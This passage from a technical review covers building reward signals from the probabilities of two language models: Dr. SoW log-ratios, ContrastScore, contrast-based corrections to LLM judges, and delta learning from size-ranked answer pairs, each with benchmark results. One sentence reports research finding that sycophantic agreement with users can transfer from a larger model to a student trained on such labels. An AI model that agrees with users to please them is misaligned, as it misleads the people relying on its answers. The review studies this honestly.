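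DPO theory suggests subtracting the log-probability given by the strong model's own reference model. Xu and colleagues tested this on models trained by several rounds of DPO, where each round uses the previous round's model as its reference. In both model families, subtracting the base model's log-probability gave higher RewardBench scores than subtracting that of the previous round's model.

This is consistent with the theory. The log-ratio should recover the reward behind a particular round of training, but that reward need not be the best predictor of human choices. The log-ratio to the base model is the sum of the log-ratios for every stage of training, while the log-ratio for a late round reflects only the change made in that round. In the Mistral series, the last round raised the Arena-Hard score only from 15.5 to 16.7.

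However, the base model was the worse choice in another Mistral family, which Xu and colleagues used for the rest of their experiments. That family consists of the Mistral 7B base model, an SFT model called OpenHermes 2.5 and a DPO-trained model called Nous Hermes 2.

| Log-ratio | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model to base model | 79.6 | 65.6 | 52.8 | 70.0 | 67.0 |
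| DPO model to base model | 89.9 | 65.6 | 62.8 | 71.9 | 71.9 |
| DPO model to SFT model | 92.2 | 60.5 | 82.4 | 73.8 | 77.2 |

(Some of the reported overall scores differ slightly from the average of the four categories.)

For any answer, the DPO model's log-ratio to the base model is the sum of its log-ratio to the SFT model and the SFT model's log-ratio to the base model. On safety, the SFT-to-base log-ratio barely distinguished good answers from bad ones, with an accuracy of 52.8%. Adding it to the DPO-to-SFT log-ratio reduced accuracy from 82.4% to 62.8%. A large gap in alignment between the two models is therefore not enough to make the score accurate. An extra stage of training helps the score only if it moved the model towards the answers people prefer.

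### Instructions for each domain

Xu and colleagues improved the score further by placing instructions before the prompt when computing both models' probabilities. The instructions contain guidelines and an example with a good answer, a bad answer and an explanation of the difference. The safety guidelines, for instance, call for firm refusals of harmful requests and playful replies to jokes. Another language model, Mixtral 8x7B, sorts the prompts by domain to determine which instructions to use, and ordinary chat prompts get no instructions.

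| Scoring method | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-to-SFT log-ratio, no instructions | 92.2 | 60.5 | 82.4 | 73.8 | 77.2 |
| Safety instructions for every prompt | 88.3 | 61.8 | 91.0 | 87.7 | 82.5 |
| Math and code instructions for every prompt | 91.6 | 60.1 | 89.9 | 89.7 | 83.0 |
| Hard-chat instructions for every prompt | 89.1 | 69.7 | 89.1 | 85.9 | 83.5 |
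| Instructions chosen by domain | 93.9 | 56.8 | 91.0 | 88.0 | 82.6 |
| Best trained reward model based on Mistral 7B | 96.6 | 60.5 | 87.0 | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 95.3 | 75.4 | 86.7 | 82.7 | 85.2 |
| ArmoRM, a trained reward model based on Llama 3 8B | 96.9 | 76.8 | 90.5 | 97.3 | 90.4 |

The two Mistral models scored 82.6 with instructions chosen by domain. This beat the best reward model trained from Mistral 7B but was well below ArmoRM.

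Matching the instructions to the domain made little difference overall. The math and code instructions raised accuracy on safety almost as much as the safety instructions did, and using any one set for every prompt scored about as well as choosing the set automatically. Even the sentence "You are a helpful AI assistant" raised the overall score by 2.9 points, mostly by increasing accuracy on reasoning from 73.8% to 87.8%. It contains no information about mathematics or code, so it may simply have made the prompts look more like those the two models were trained on.

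On safety, the instructions added information of their own. Xu and colleagues scored answers by comparing a single model's probabilities with and without the safety guidelines. This score was 82.3% accurate on safety, about the same as the log-ratio of the DPO and SFT models without instructions, but only 50% to 58% accurate in the other domains. The 91.0% on safety therefore comes from both the written definition of safe behaviour and the difference between the models. However, the instructions alone did not make the DPO model a good judge. It scored 50.0 overall when given them and asked to judge the answers directly.

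Xu and colleagues also used RewardBench to compare versions of the safety guidelines, so the instructions could have been fitted to the test. For example, they kept four guidelines because adding a fifth lowered the overall score from 79.9 to 77.0. But they also had a language model write safety guidelines, which they tuned on a separate dataset. With an example added, these scored 81.8 on RewardBench, compared with 82.5 for the handwritten ones, so fitting to the test probably accounts for little of the gain.

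### Training a model on the labels

To test whether training on the labels improves a model, Xu and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write 32 answers to each prompt in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They paired the highest-scoring answer, as the chosen one, with a random other answer, as the rejected one, and limited how much the two could differ in length. They then trained the same Llama model on these pairs with SimPO, a method related to DPO that uses average log-probability per token and needs no reference model.

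| Source of the labels | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, length-controlled | Arena-Hard win rate | Average answer length on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.9% | 22.3% | 1,899 |
| SFT-to-base log-ratio | 23.3% | 23.5% | 1,720 |
| SFT-to-base log-ratio, instructions by domain | 27.5% | 30.4% | 1,888 |
| DPO-to-SFT log-ratio | 39.9% | 34.6% | 2,008 |
| DPO-to-SFT log-ratio, safety instructions for every prompt | 30.0% | 39.4% | 2,850 |
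| DPO-to-SFT log-ratio, instructions by domain | 40.7% | 37.4% | 2,229 |
| ArmoRM | 55.2% | 30.6% | 1,651 |

The full method raised the Llama model's win rate by 17.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 15.1 on Arena-Hard. Most of this improvement came from the log-ratio alone. The instructions added 2.8 points on Arena-Hard and less than a point on AlpacaEval 2. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation marked out of 10, the model scored 8.1 before training with the full method and 8.0 after.

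The labels from the SFT and base models, neither of which had been through preference training, were nearly useless without instructions. Dr. SoW therefore reuses what the strong model learned from earlier preference training, rather than removing the need for preference data. This can still save a lot of work, because many preference-trained models are freely available.

Whether ArmoRM or Dr. SoW does better depends on whether the benchmark corrects for length. The model trained on ArmoRM's labels wrote the shortest answers, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 14.5 points above Dr. SoW's. Dr. SoW was ahead on Arena-Hard, where the reported win rates are not corrected for length. The model that wrote the longest answers had the highest Arena-Hard score but did much worse on AlpacaEval 2 after the correction for length.

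### Length and style

The log-ratio depends on length, which could bias the labels. The length threshold seems to have limited this effect in the training experiment, since the model trained on labels from the plain DPO-to-SFT log-ratio wrote answers only 6% longer than before. Without a threshold, the bias could be larger when the raw score is used to compare answers of very different lengths.

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested for this kind of bias in *RM-Bench*. They took correct and incorrect answers in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. They measured accuracy when the correct answer had the more elaborate style, when the styles matched, and when the incorrect answer did.

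| Model | Correct answer more elaborate | Same style | Incorrect answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 13B, scored by its DPO log-ratio | 86.9% | 66.7% | 37.7% |
| SOLAR 10.7B Instruct, scored by its DPO log-ratio | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Skywork-Reward 8B, a trained reward model | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |

The Tulu log-ratio favoured elaborate answers so strongly that it did worse than chance when the elaborate answer was wrong. The SOLAR log-ratio favoured plainer answers. The trained reward model also favoured elaborate answers, so that bias is not unique to log-ratios.

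Liu and colleagues raise another problem with reward benchmarks. To save money, benchmark developers often take the better answer from a stronger language model and the worse one from a weaker model. A reward model can then score well by recognising the style of strong models. This is a particular concern for Dr. SoW, because the log-ratio of two models is the statistically optimal test of which one wrote a text. A high score on such pairs may come partly from detecting which model wrote each answer rather than from judging quality. RM-Bench mostly avoids the problem by having GPT-4o write both answers.

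### Comparisons with trained reward models

Some of the prompts and answers a labeller scores will be unlike those in its training data. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared DPO's implicit reward with conventional reward models trained on the same preferences. They used three language models and three training datasets, and tested each trained model on held-out pairs from its own training dataset and on pairs from five others.

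On familiar data, the two kinds of reward were about equal, with the conventional model ahead in 52% of the comparisons. On unfamiliar data, the conventional model was ahead in more than 90%. The implicit reward was 3 points less accurate on average and 7 points less accurate in the worst case.

Lin and colleagues also used both kinds of reward to label new training data, which is what Dr. SoW is intended for. They started from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model that had a length-controlled win rate of 10.1% on AlpacaEval after DPO. Two more rounds of training raised the win rate to 13.9% with labels from the conventional reward model, but only to 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward.

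One likely cause is that implicit reward models are sensitive to exact wording, as Razin and colleagues found. In their simplest experiment, they trained both kinds of reward model to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed, using four fixed wordings of each. Both learned these wordings perfectly. When they paraphrased the answers, the conventional models still made no mistakes, but the implicit ones picked the right answer only about 2% of the time, far below chance.

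The effect was smaller but still clear on ordinary preference data. After training on UltraFeedback, the implicit models were 64.6% accurate on held-out pairs and the conventional ones 75.2%. Removing the reference model from the score did not explain the gap, so the subtraction doesn't seem to be the cause.

The evidence conflicts on whether implicit or conventional reward models are more accurate in unfamiliar subject areas. In Razin and colleagues' tests on mathematics and code, the implicit models were 72.0% accurate and the conventional ones 62.1%. But when Lin and colleagues trained a Gemma model on UltraFeedback and tested it on RewardBench's reasoning questions, the implicit reward was 71.7% accurate and the conventional one 83.0%. With Chatbot Arena data, the implicit reward did better on the same questions, so the training data also seems to matter.

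Both studies tested only DPO models against their own reference models. A Dr. SoW pair can span several stages of training, which might make its score either more or less robust.

### Results on newer benchmarks

RM-Bench provides the best evidence in favour of log-ratios. Liu and colleagues compared DPO models with conventional reward models trained on the same four datasets.

| Training data | DPO model alone | Conventional reward model | DPO log-ratio |
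|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 54.4% | 60.1% | 62.1% |
| StackExchange | 53.6% | 56.9% | 59.9% |
| Nectar | 44.6% | 54.1% | 58.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 47.8% | 52.2% | 57.5% |

The log-ratio was the most accurate method every time. The strong (DPO) model's log-probability alone was the least accurate and fell below chance on two datasets. Subtracting the reference model's log-probability improved accuracy by 6 to 14 points.

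A later benchmark, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), gave the opposite ranking. It tests whether reward models adapt to what a particular user wants. For each task, language models wrote four answers in different styles, then a separate prompt to suit each answer, so an answer that is right for one prompt can be wrong for another. One prompt about armed robbery, for example, asks for a precise definition for legal documents, while another asks for an explanation that would hold teenagers' attention.

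The conventional reward model from the Tulu 3 8B family chose correctly between two answers 62.7% of the time, and the family's DPO model did so 55.4% of the time. When picking the best of four answers, where chance is 25%, they scored 39.3% and 31.1%. Zhou and Li used language models to write the test, so it may not match what real users ask for. Still, the low scores suggest that DPO's implicit reward mostly reflects a general preference for certain answers and adapts only slightly to the request. RM-Bench mainly tests whether an answer is correct or safe, which may be why log-ratios did better there.

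Dr. SoW's score of 82.6 also comes from a comparatively easy test. Reward models score much lower on *RewardBench 2* (2025), especially in following instructions, mathematics and factual accuracy. A conventional reward model that the benchmark's developers trained from Llama 3.1 70B scored 76.1.

Xu and colleagues suggest that Dr. SoW could also score the individual steps of a mathematical solution, but evidence from ordinary DPO models is discouraging. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* tested them on ProcessBench, which requires finding mistakes in worked solutions. The DPO log-ratio scored 23.2 out of 100 when it covered the whole solution up to each step, and 27.8 when it covered only that step.

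## ContrastScore and the grading of text by two models

Dr. SoW ranks two answers to the same prompt. Developers of translation and summarisation systems often need to grade each text individually and compare the grades across many texts. Contrastive decoding was built to choose words, so it cannot grade texts without modification.

A decoder needs only one good token at each position, so it can discard almost the whole vocabulary. But a grader has to score text from another source, including tokens the large model would never have chosen. The plausibility rule gives every discarded token a score of minus infinity, so one unexpected name would give an otherwise excellent translation the lowest possible score.

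Without the rule, only the plain log-ratio remains, with its exaggerated values for improbable tokens. It is also zero wherever the two models agree, whether both give a token a probability of 0.9 or 0.1. Ordinary text that both models predict well therefore scores no better than text that both predict poorly. *ContrastScore* (Wang, Larionov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formula meant to avoid these problems.

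### Grading by likelihood

ContrastScore builds on BARTScore, a 2021 metric that uses a single model. The score is the average log-probability that the model assigns to the tokens of a summary, given a source text such as a news article.

The drawback is that likelihood also depends on wording and sentence structure, even when the meaning stays the same. Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, found that this affects models that rate text in response to a prompt, too. They measured the bias as

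BiasScore = rank correlation between a text's likelihood and (model's rating − human rating)

A positive BiasScore means the model overrates likely text. For English sentences written from structured data, the score was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for Llama 2 13B. Ohi and colleagues used Llama 2's likelihoods for both models because GPT-3.5's were unavailable.

The bias was stronger for relevance (0.43 and 0.28) than for fluency (0.26 and 0.20). Likelihood is a reasonable sign of fluency but a weaker sign of whether a sentence reports the right facts. When Ohi and colleagues put eight of the most biased examples in the prompt, along with their human ratings, GPT-3.5's BiasScore fell only to 0.32, but its correlation with human ratings rose from 0.48 to 0.58.

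### Earlier size contrasts as measures of quality

In *Open-Domain Text Evaluation via Contrastive Distribution Methods*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had already graded text with a plain contrast between a larger and a smaller model. They assume that models in one family improve with size, so a text whose probability rises with model size is the kind that better models produce. They acknowledge that the assumption may not always hold.

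One of Lu and colleagues' two methods combines the log-ratios of a text's tokens into a score. Because a simple sum is sensitive to length and to improbable tokens, they compared several ways of combining the values. The other method reverses the contrast, starting from the small model and moving away from the large one, to insert flawed passages into good text. It then trains a classifier to tell the flawed versions from the originals. They report better agreement with human judgements of dialogue coherence and common sense than G-Eval achieves by prompting a large model for a rating.

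In *ScalingFilter*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) used a plain ratio to select training data. They divided each web document's perplexity under a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model by its perplexity under a 774-million-parameter one, which ranks documents in the same order as the average log-ratio per token. They then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the top 70%. It averaged 51.3% on standard tests, compared with 50.2% when they filtered by the larger model's perplexity alone and 48.2% with random selection. These tests measure how useful the documents are for training, which is not the same as how much readers like them.

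### The ContrastScore formula

ContrastScore subtracts probabilities instead of log-probabilities:

score = average over tokens of log | p_expert − γ p_amateur |

As in contrastive decoding, the expert is the larger model and the amateur is the smaller one. Wang and colleagues set γ to 0.1. The table uses invented probabilities to compare the three scores for single tokens.

| Expert | Amateur | Expert's log-probability | Plain log-ratio | ContrastScore |
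|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.11 | 0 | −0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.30 | 0 | −2.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.69 | 1.61 | −0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | −2.30 | −1.61 | −3.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | −6.91 | −5.30 | −3.96 |

The plain log-ratio is the same in the first two rows, but ContrastScore is much higher for the token that both models rate as likely than for the one both rate as unlikely. In the third row, the expert gives the token a much higher probability than the weaker model does, but ContrastScore barely differs from the expert's log-probability.

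Some algebra shows why. When the expert's probability is more than a tenth of the amateur's,

log(p_expert − 0.1 p_amateur) = log p_expert + log(1 − 0.1 p_amateur / p_expert)

If the expert gives a token at least as much probability as the amateur does, the last term lies between −0.11 and 0, so the score is almost the expert's likelihood. The amateur matters mainly when it gives the token a higher probability than the expert does. The penalty grows as the amateur's probability approaches ten times the expert's, where the formula takes the logarithm of zero. Beyond that point, the absolute value makes the penalty shrink. Once the amateur's probability is more than twenty times the expert's, as in the last row, the token scores higher than it would with the expert alone.

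Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the formula favours the amateur in some ranges, and their case study depends on this. The task was to translate a Chinese question about where to find a product's anti-counterfeiting mark, and human raters preferred a translation ending in "logo" to one ending in "product". The expert, Qwen2.5 3B, gave "logo" a probability of only 0.0005 and ranked that translation second. The half-billion-parameter amateur gave "logo" a probability of 0.066, which raised the token's adjusted probability to 0.006 and put the translation first. The plain log-ratio would have strongly favoured "product". ContrastScore corrected the ranking because the smaller model gave the preferred word a much higher probability than the larger model did, so the example does not support the idea that text is better when a larger model favours it.

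### Agreement with human ratings

Wang and colleagues used instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They graded summaries of news articles from two datasets, SummEval and QAGS-XSUM, and translations from the 2022 and 2023 rounds of an annual competition. The table gives the average correlation with human ratings. "Averaged" means the grader used the mean of the two models' probabilities.

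| Grader | Summaries | Translations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B alone | 0.406 | 0.465 |
| Llama 3B and 1B, averaged | 0.409 | 0.396 |
| Llama 3B and 1B, ContrastScore | 0.431 | 0.419 |
| Llama 8B and 3B, averaged | 0.428 | 0.452 |
| Llama 8B and 3B, ContrastScore | 0.463 | 0.483 |
| Qwen 7B alone | 0.372 | 0.449 |
| Qwen 3B and 0.5B, averaged | 0.382 | 0.430 |
| Qwen 3B and 0.5B, ContrastScore | 0.398 | 0.463 |
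| Qwen 7B and 3B, averaged | 0.383 | 0.460 |
| Qwen 7B and 3B, ContrastScore | 0.403 | 0.481 |

ContrastScore beat simple averaging with every pair in the table, so using a second model does not by itself explain the gain. Two small models also beat the single larger one in three of the four comparisons. The exception was translation with Llama, where most of the shortfall came from Hebrew, which the small Llama models handled badly.

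For summaries, the larger model was a weak baseline because it was not clearly better than smaller models. The three Qwen models, used alone, had almost the same correlation with human ratings (0.367 to 0.373), though the largest has about 14 times as many parameters as the smallest. Llama 1B agreed with human ratings of coherence better than Llama 8B did (0.417 versus 0.368).

The gains also varied by criterion. Adding the 3B amateur to Llama 8B raised the correlation for factuality from 0.205 to 0.323 and for coherence from 0.368 to 0.462, but did not change the correlation for consistency with the article. The factuality figures come from only 239 summaries.

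Two small models can grade text faster than one larger model. Llama 3B and 1B together graded 39 summaries per second, compared with 26 for Llama 8B, and the small Qwen pair was 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as Qwen 7B. The pairs with the highest correlations don't have this advantage, because they run the large model as well as a smaller one. Wang and colleagues say that ContrastScore falls short of the best specialised metrics, some of which use much larger models or are trained on human ratings.

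### Bias towards likely text

ContrastScore reduced the bias that Ohi and colleagues defined. On the 2022 translations, the BiasScore was 0.297 for Llama 8B alone, 0.106 for ContrastScore with Llama 8B and 3B, and 0.058 with 3B and 1B. On SummEval, the figures were 0.381, 0.240 and 0.183. The reductions were smaller with Qwen, and on QAGS-XSUM, averaging the Qwen models' probabilities gave slightly less bias than ContrastScore.

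A grader that uses likelihood as its grade will almost always show some bias as measured by BiasScore, because likelihood is part of both quantities being correlated. A grader with a low BiasScore is not necessarily accurate. Ohi and colleagues point out that random ratings would have a BiasScore of zero. On translations, the least biased Llama pair agreed with people less than the more biased Llama 8B did.

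This test covers the likelihood of a text but not its length. Averaging over tokens stops the score from falling automatically as a text gets longer, but a grader can still favour long or short texts for other reasons.

### What the human ratings cover

Annotators rated the translations by marking individual errors. People rated the summaries for coherence, fluency, relevance, consistency with the article and factual accuracy. In both tasks, the source text largely determines what a good output should contain, and a model that has read the source can recognise much of that content.

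Preferences between assistants' answers also depend on qualities such as tone, for which a size contrast is a weaker guide. Judgements of safety can even conflict with textual quality. If a user asks how to make a weapon, clear and accurate instructions might be a very probable continuation, but a refusal is the better answer. ContrastScore's results therefore support using a size contrast as a small correction to likelihood on tasks with a source text, but they leave its value for alignment largely untested.

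### Subtracting a weaker judge

Likelihood also affects how language models judge assistants' answers. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) found in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that most of the models they tested favoured answers with lower perplexity, whether or not the models had written those answers themselves.

If a weaker model shares a judge's bias, subtracting the weaker model's score from the judge's might remove that bias. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Mitigating the Bias of Large Language Model Evaluation*. They scored each answer by its probability under OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had been trained to follow instructions, and subtracted a weighted version of its score under davinci-002, which had not. An answer that is likely under both models may just be fluent, but one that is likely only under the instruction-tuned model probably does what the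 user asked.

The test Zhou and colleagues used, LLMBar, includes four sets of pairs in which the worse answer ignores the instruction but looks better on the surface. Average accuracy across these sets and one set of ordinary pairs rose from 48.9% to 67.0%, but accuracy on the ordinary pairs rose only from 70.0% to 71.5%. Accuracy fell on both kinds of pair when the weight on the base model exceeded 0.8. They explain that people also value fluency and detail, so a judge shouldn't ignore these qualities completely.

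GPT-4 did not provide the probabilities that this method needs, so it was prompted to rate superficial quality separately, and that rating was subtracted. The best version raised the average from 65.2% to 69.8%, but accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 88.0% to 83.5%.

Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used a size contrast to correct a different fault. Judges often favour a particular number regardless of the text. When asked to rate summaries from 2 to 6, Llama models mostly answered 4, while the smaller Qwen2.5 models favoured 2. Fujinuma therefore computed, for each possible rating,

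log p(rating, large judge) − λ log p(rating, small judge)

Suppose the large judge assigns a probability of 0.5 to a rating of 2 and 0.4 to a rating of 3, while the small judge assigns them 0.8 and 0.1. With λ at 0.5, the score is −0.58 for a rating of 2 and 0.24 for a rating of 3, so the rating changes from 2 to 3.

The table shows the rank correlation between Qwen2.5 14B's ratings and human ratings of coherence in SummEval, with and without subtracting the 3B model.

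| Rating scale | 14B alone | 14B minus 3B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0.452 | 0.458 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.468 | 0.470 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.313 | 0.426 |
| 3 to 7 | 0.336 | 0.398 |

Nearly all the benefit came on the two unusual scales, but the ordinary 1-to-5 scale with no subtraction worked better than the corrected judge did on either of them. Fujinuma also tuned λ and a temperature for each pair of models and each scale. On the 1-to-5 scale, the chosen λ was 0.01, so the small judge had almost no influence.

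The 3B model was useless as a judge by itself because about 98% of its outputs contained no valid rating, but its probabilities still showed a bias that it shared with the larger model. Replacing it with the 7B model, a better judge, lowered the correlation on the 1-to-5 scale to 0.282, which Fujinuma attributes to the 7B model also favouring correct ratings. Results were weaker for relevance than for coherence. Llama 8B's average correlation barely changed, and Qwen 7B's correlation on the 2-to-6 scale fell from 0.398 to 0.134.

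### Biases that a subtraction may miss

More recent work suggests that likelihood accounts for only part of judges' biases. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between the difference in perplexity and the judge's preference for pairs of answers in different languages. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that judges still favoured their own outputs when the comparison was limited to the texts most predictable to them. This bias was clear on programming tasks and slight on medical ones.

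Judges don't all share the same biases. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five models on answers to everyday requests. Three preferred longer answers, Claude preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. Subtracting the scores of a judge that favors long answers from those of a judge that favors short ones would make the second judge's bias worse. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that even strong judges and reward models remained highly susceptible to several biases, so using a stronger judge isn't a complete solution.

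Two papers from 2026 work in the opposite direction, adjusting a weaker judge's ratings to match those of a stronger one. *Who Drifted* (2026) found that this removes a weaker judge's overall tendency to rate too high but cannot add distinctions that the judge never made. The weaker judge's ratings of verbosity, for example, carried almost no information about the stronger judge's ratings. In *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026), the small judge closest to GPT-5 was Qwen3.5 2B, ahead of the much larger Llama 3.1 8B, and calibration more than doubled Qwen's average distance from GPT-5, from 0.082 to 0.197. The difference in size between two judges is therefore a poor guide to how much their ratings differ or how much correction one of them needs.

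## Delta learning and the larger model's answer as the preferred one

Dr. SoW and ContrastScore compute two models' probabilities for an existing text. A developer can also build preference pairs without computing probabilities, by having two models of different sizes answer the same prompt and marking the larger model's answer as chosen and the smaller model's as rejected. Nobody compares the answers, so the label depends only on which model wrote each one.

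### Ranking answers by size and prompt

*Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used an early version of this idea to train an assistant called ALMoST. The answers came from Meta's original LLaMA models, which had only learned to predict text and needed example conversations in the prompt to behave like assistants. Kim and colleagues therefore ranked answers by prompt as well as by model size, assuming that a larger model usually answers better and that more or better examples also help. This gave five set-ups, listed from best to worst.

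| Rank | Model size | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30B | 3, written by Kim and colleagues to encourage fuller answers |
| 2 | 30B | 5, from a standard set |
| 3 | 13B | 3, from the standard set |
| 4 | 7B | 3, from the standard set |
| 5 | 7B | 1, from the standard set |

Each set-up answered 10,000 prompts. Many of the resulting labels were wrong, so Kim and colleagues applied two filters. One removed answers with phrases such as "I don't know" and pairs whose chosen answer was suspiciously short. The other kept a pair only if a separate reward model, trained on answers from the question site Stack Exchange, also scored the chosen answer higher.

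A reward model trained on the remaining 13,687 pairs picked the answer that people preferred 65.2% of the time on a dataset about helpfulness. Always picking the longer answer would have scored 59.4%, and a reward model trained on 43,835 human-labelled pairs scored 71.8%. Without the filter for phrases and length, accuracy fell to 55.5%, so the ranking by size and prompt did better than picking the longer answer only when the pairs were filtered.

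Size also mattered less than the prompt. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 compare responses from several set-ups with those from Alpaca 7B, an early open assistant, 160 times per set-up. The 7-billion-parameter model won 52 comparisons with fuller examples in its prompt, while the 30-billion-parameter model won 39 with five standard examples. With the fuller examples, wins rose with size, to 59 at 13 billion parameters and 77 at 30 billion.

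### The delta learning hypothesis

ALMoST had 7 billion parameters, so it learned partly from much larger models. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) asked whether a student can also improve when the better of the two answers is no better than its own.

They write μ(x, y) for the quality of an answer y to a prompt x, which could be human preference or anything else a developer wants to increase. The hypothesis is that natural preference pairs exist in which the chosen answer has a higher μ than the rejected one and two further conditions hold:

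- The chosen answer is no better than the student's current ability, so SFT on such answers makes the student worse or at best doesn't help.
- Preference training on the pairs makes the student better than the chosen answers.

The delta is the difference in μ between the two answers. The hypothesis implies that some pairs with a positive delta are useful, but not that all of them are.

Geng and colleagues took the UltraFeedback preference data and removed all answers from models that rank near or above Llama 3.2 3B on a public leaderboard. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a much better model, on the rest. Its average over eight benchmarks was 63.9 before this training, and either 56.1 after SFT on the chosen answers or 64.5 after DPO on the same answers paired with the rejected ones.

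### The reward behind the labels

Labelling by size involves no log-ratio, but the labels contain one implicitly. Suppose that the larger model always writes the chosen answer and the smaller one always writes the rejected answer, and that both sample at random from their own probabilities, p_large and p_small. An observer sees answers A and B without knowing who wrote which. Either the larger model wrote A and the smaller one B, or the reverse. The probability that A has the "chosen" label is therefore

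P(A chosen) = p_large(A) p_small(B) / (p_large(A) p_small(B) + p_large(B) p_small(A))

Dividing the top and bottom by p_large(A) p_small(B) gives

P(A chosen) = σ( log(p_large(A) / p_small(A)) − log(p_large(B) / p_small(B)) )

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the log-ratio of the larger model's probability to the smaller model's as the reward. With unlimited data, this reward fits the labels best, up to an added constant that depends only on the prompt.

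For example, if the larger model gives A and B probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and the smaller model gives them 0.1 and 0.2, the first formula gives 0.06 / 0.07, or about 0.86. The log-ratios are 1.10 and −0.69, which differ by 1.79, and σ(1.79) is also about 0.86.

DPO fits its implicit reward to the labels, so an ideal student would end with

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × (p_large(y | x) / p_small(y | x))^(1/β)

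When β is 1, this is the sum used in emulated fine-tuning, applied to whole answers. Delta learning approximates it from text, so it requires neither a shared vocabulary nor access to the models' logits.

Real training stops well short of this ideal. In some experiments, Geng and colleagues also used greedy decoding, where each model picks its most probable token at every step. Each prompt then has only one answer from each model, so the student has to learn the general difference between the models from many prompts.

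The derivation also shows that the best-fitting reward, which is the log-ratio Dr. SoW computes directly, has the weakness of favouring everything that distinguishes the larger model from the smaller one, including its style and any tendency to agree with users. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that this tendency can transfer to the student.

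### Tests with a known difference

To check that a student can go beyond its training examples, Geng and colleagues chose a quality that is easy to count, the number of bold section headings. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote 5.9 per answer.

| Training | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 headings | – | 24.6 |
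| SFT | 3 headings | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 headings | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate answers with three headings reduced the number of headings it wrote. Training it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two raised the number to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. In the controls, reversing the labels had the opposite effect and pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost no effect, so the direction of the difference caused the change.

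The result supports the hypothesis if more headings are always better, but a person who wanted three headings would find the trained model useless. The pairs favored more headings without setting a limit, and after DPO the model produced far more headings than any example in its training data.

To test general quality, Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 50,000 prompts to prefer its own answers to those of the smaller Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. Because the 8B model wrote the preferred answers itself, they were exactly as good as its own output. Its average benchmark score rose from 63.9 to 64.3, with gains on seven of eight benchmarks. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2.

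In this case, the larger model is also the reference model, so the ideal solution becomes

π ∝ p_large × (p_large / p_small)^(1/β)

This has the same form as O'Brien and Lewis's weighted contrastive decoding, with the 8-billion-parameter model as the expert, the 3-billion-parameter model as the amateur, and 1/β in place of λ. Training builds the contrast into the model's weights, so the smaller model isn't needed afterwards. The 0.4-point gain is modest, but the training used no information from a better model or a judge.

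### Small models in place of GPT-4o

The main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly documented model that had been through SFT but not preference training. Its developers had built their preference data with large models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o score the answers, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the 271,000 prompts, replaced all the answers with ones from small models, and labelled the larger model's answer in each pair as the preferred one.

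| Preference data | Chosen model's own average | Student's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

The averages cover 11 benchmarks. The best small pair matched the original data, even though GPT-4o rated its chosen answers lower, at an average of 3.98 out of 5 compared with 4.44. Training OLMo-2-7B-SFT on the same pair's answers raised its average from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for its own judged data.

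Qwen 2.5 3B was about as good as the student overall, but their strengths differed. It scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, about twice the student's 31.2, so the student's improvement to 42.6 may be ordinary learning from a model that is better at math. The results on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, fit the hypothesis better. The student's score rose from 71.3 to 78.6, although Qwen 2.5 3B scored only 64.0. AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark closest to human preference, accounts for more than a third of the total gain. The student's score there rose from 12.2 to 36.1, while Qwen 2.5 3B scored 17.8.

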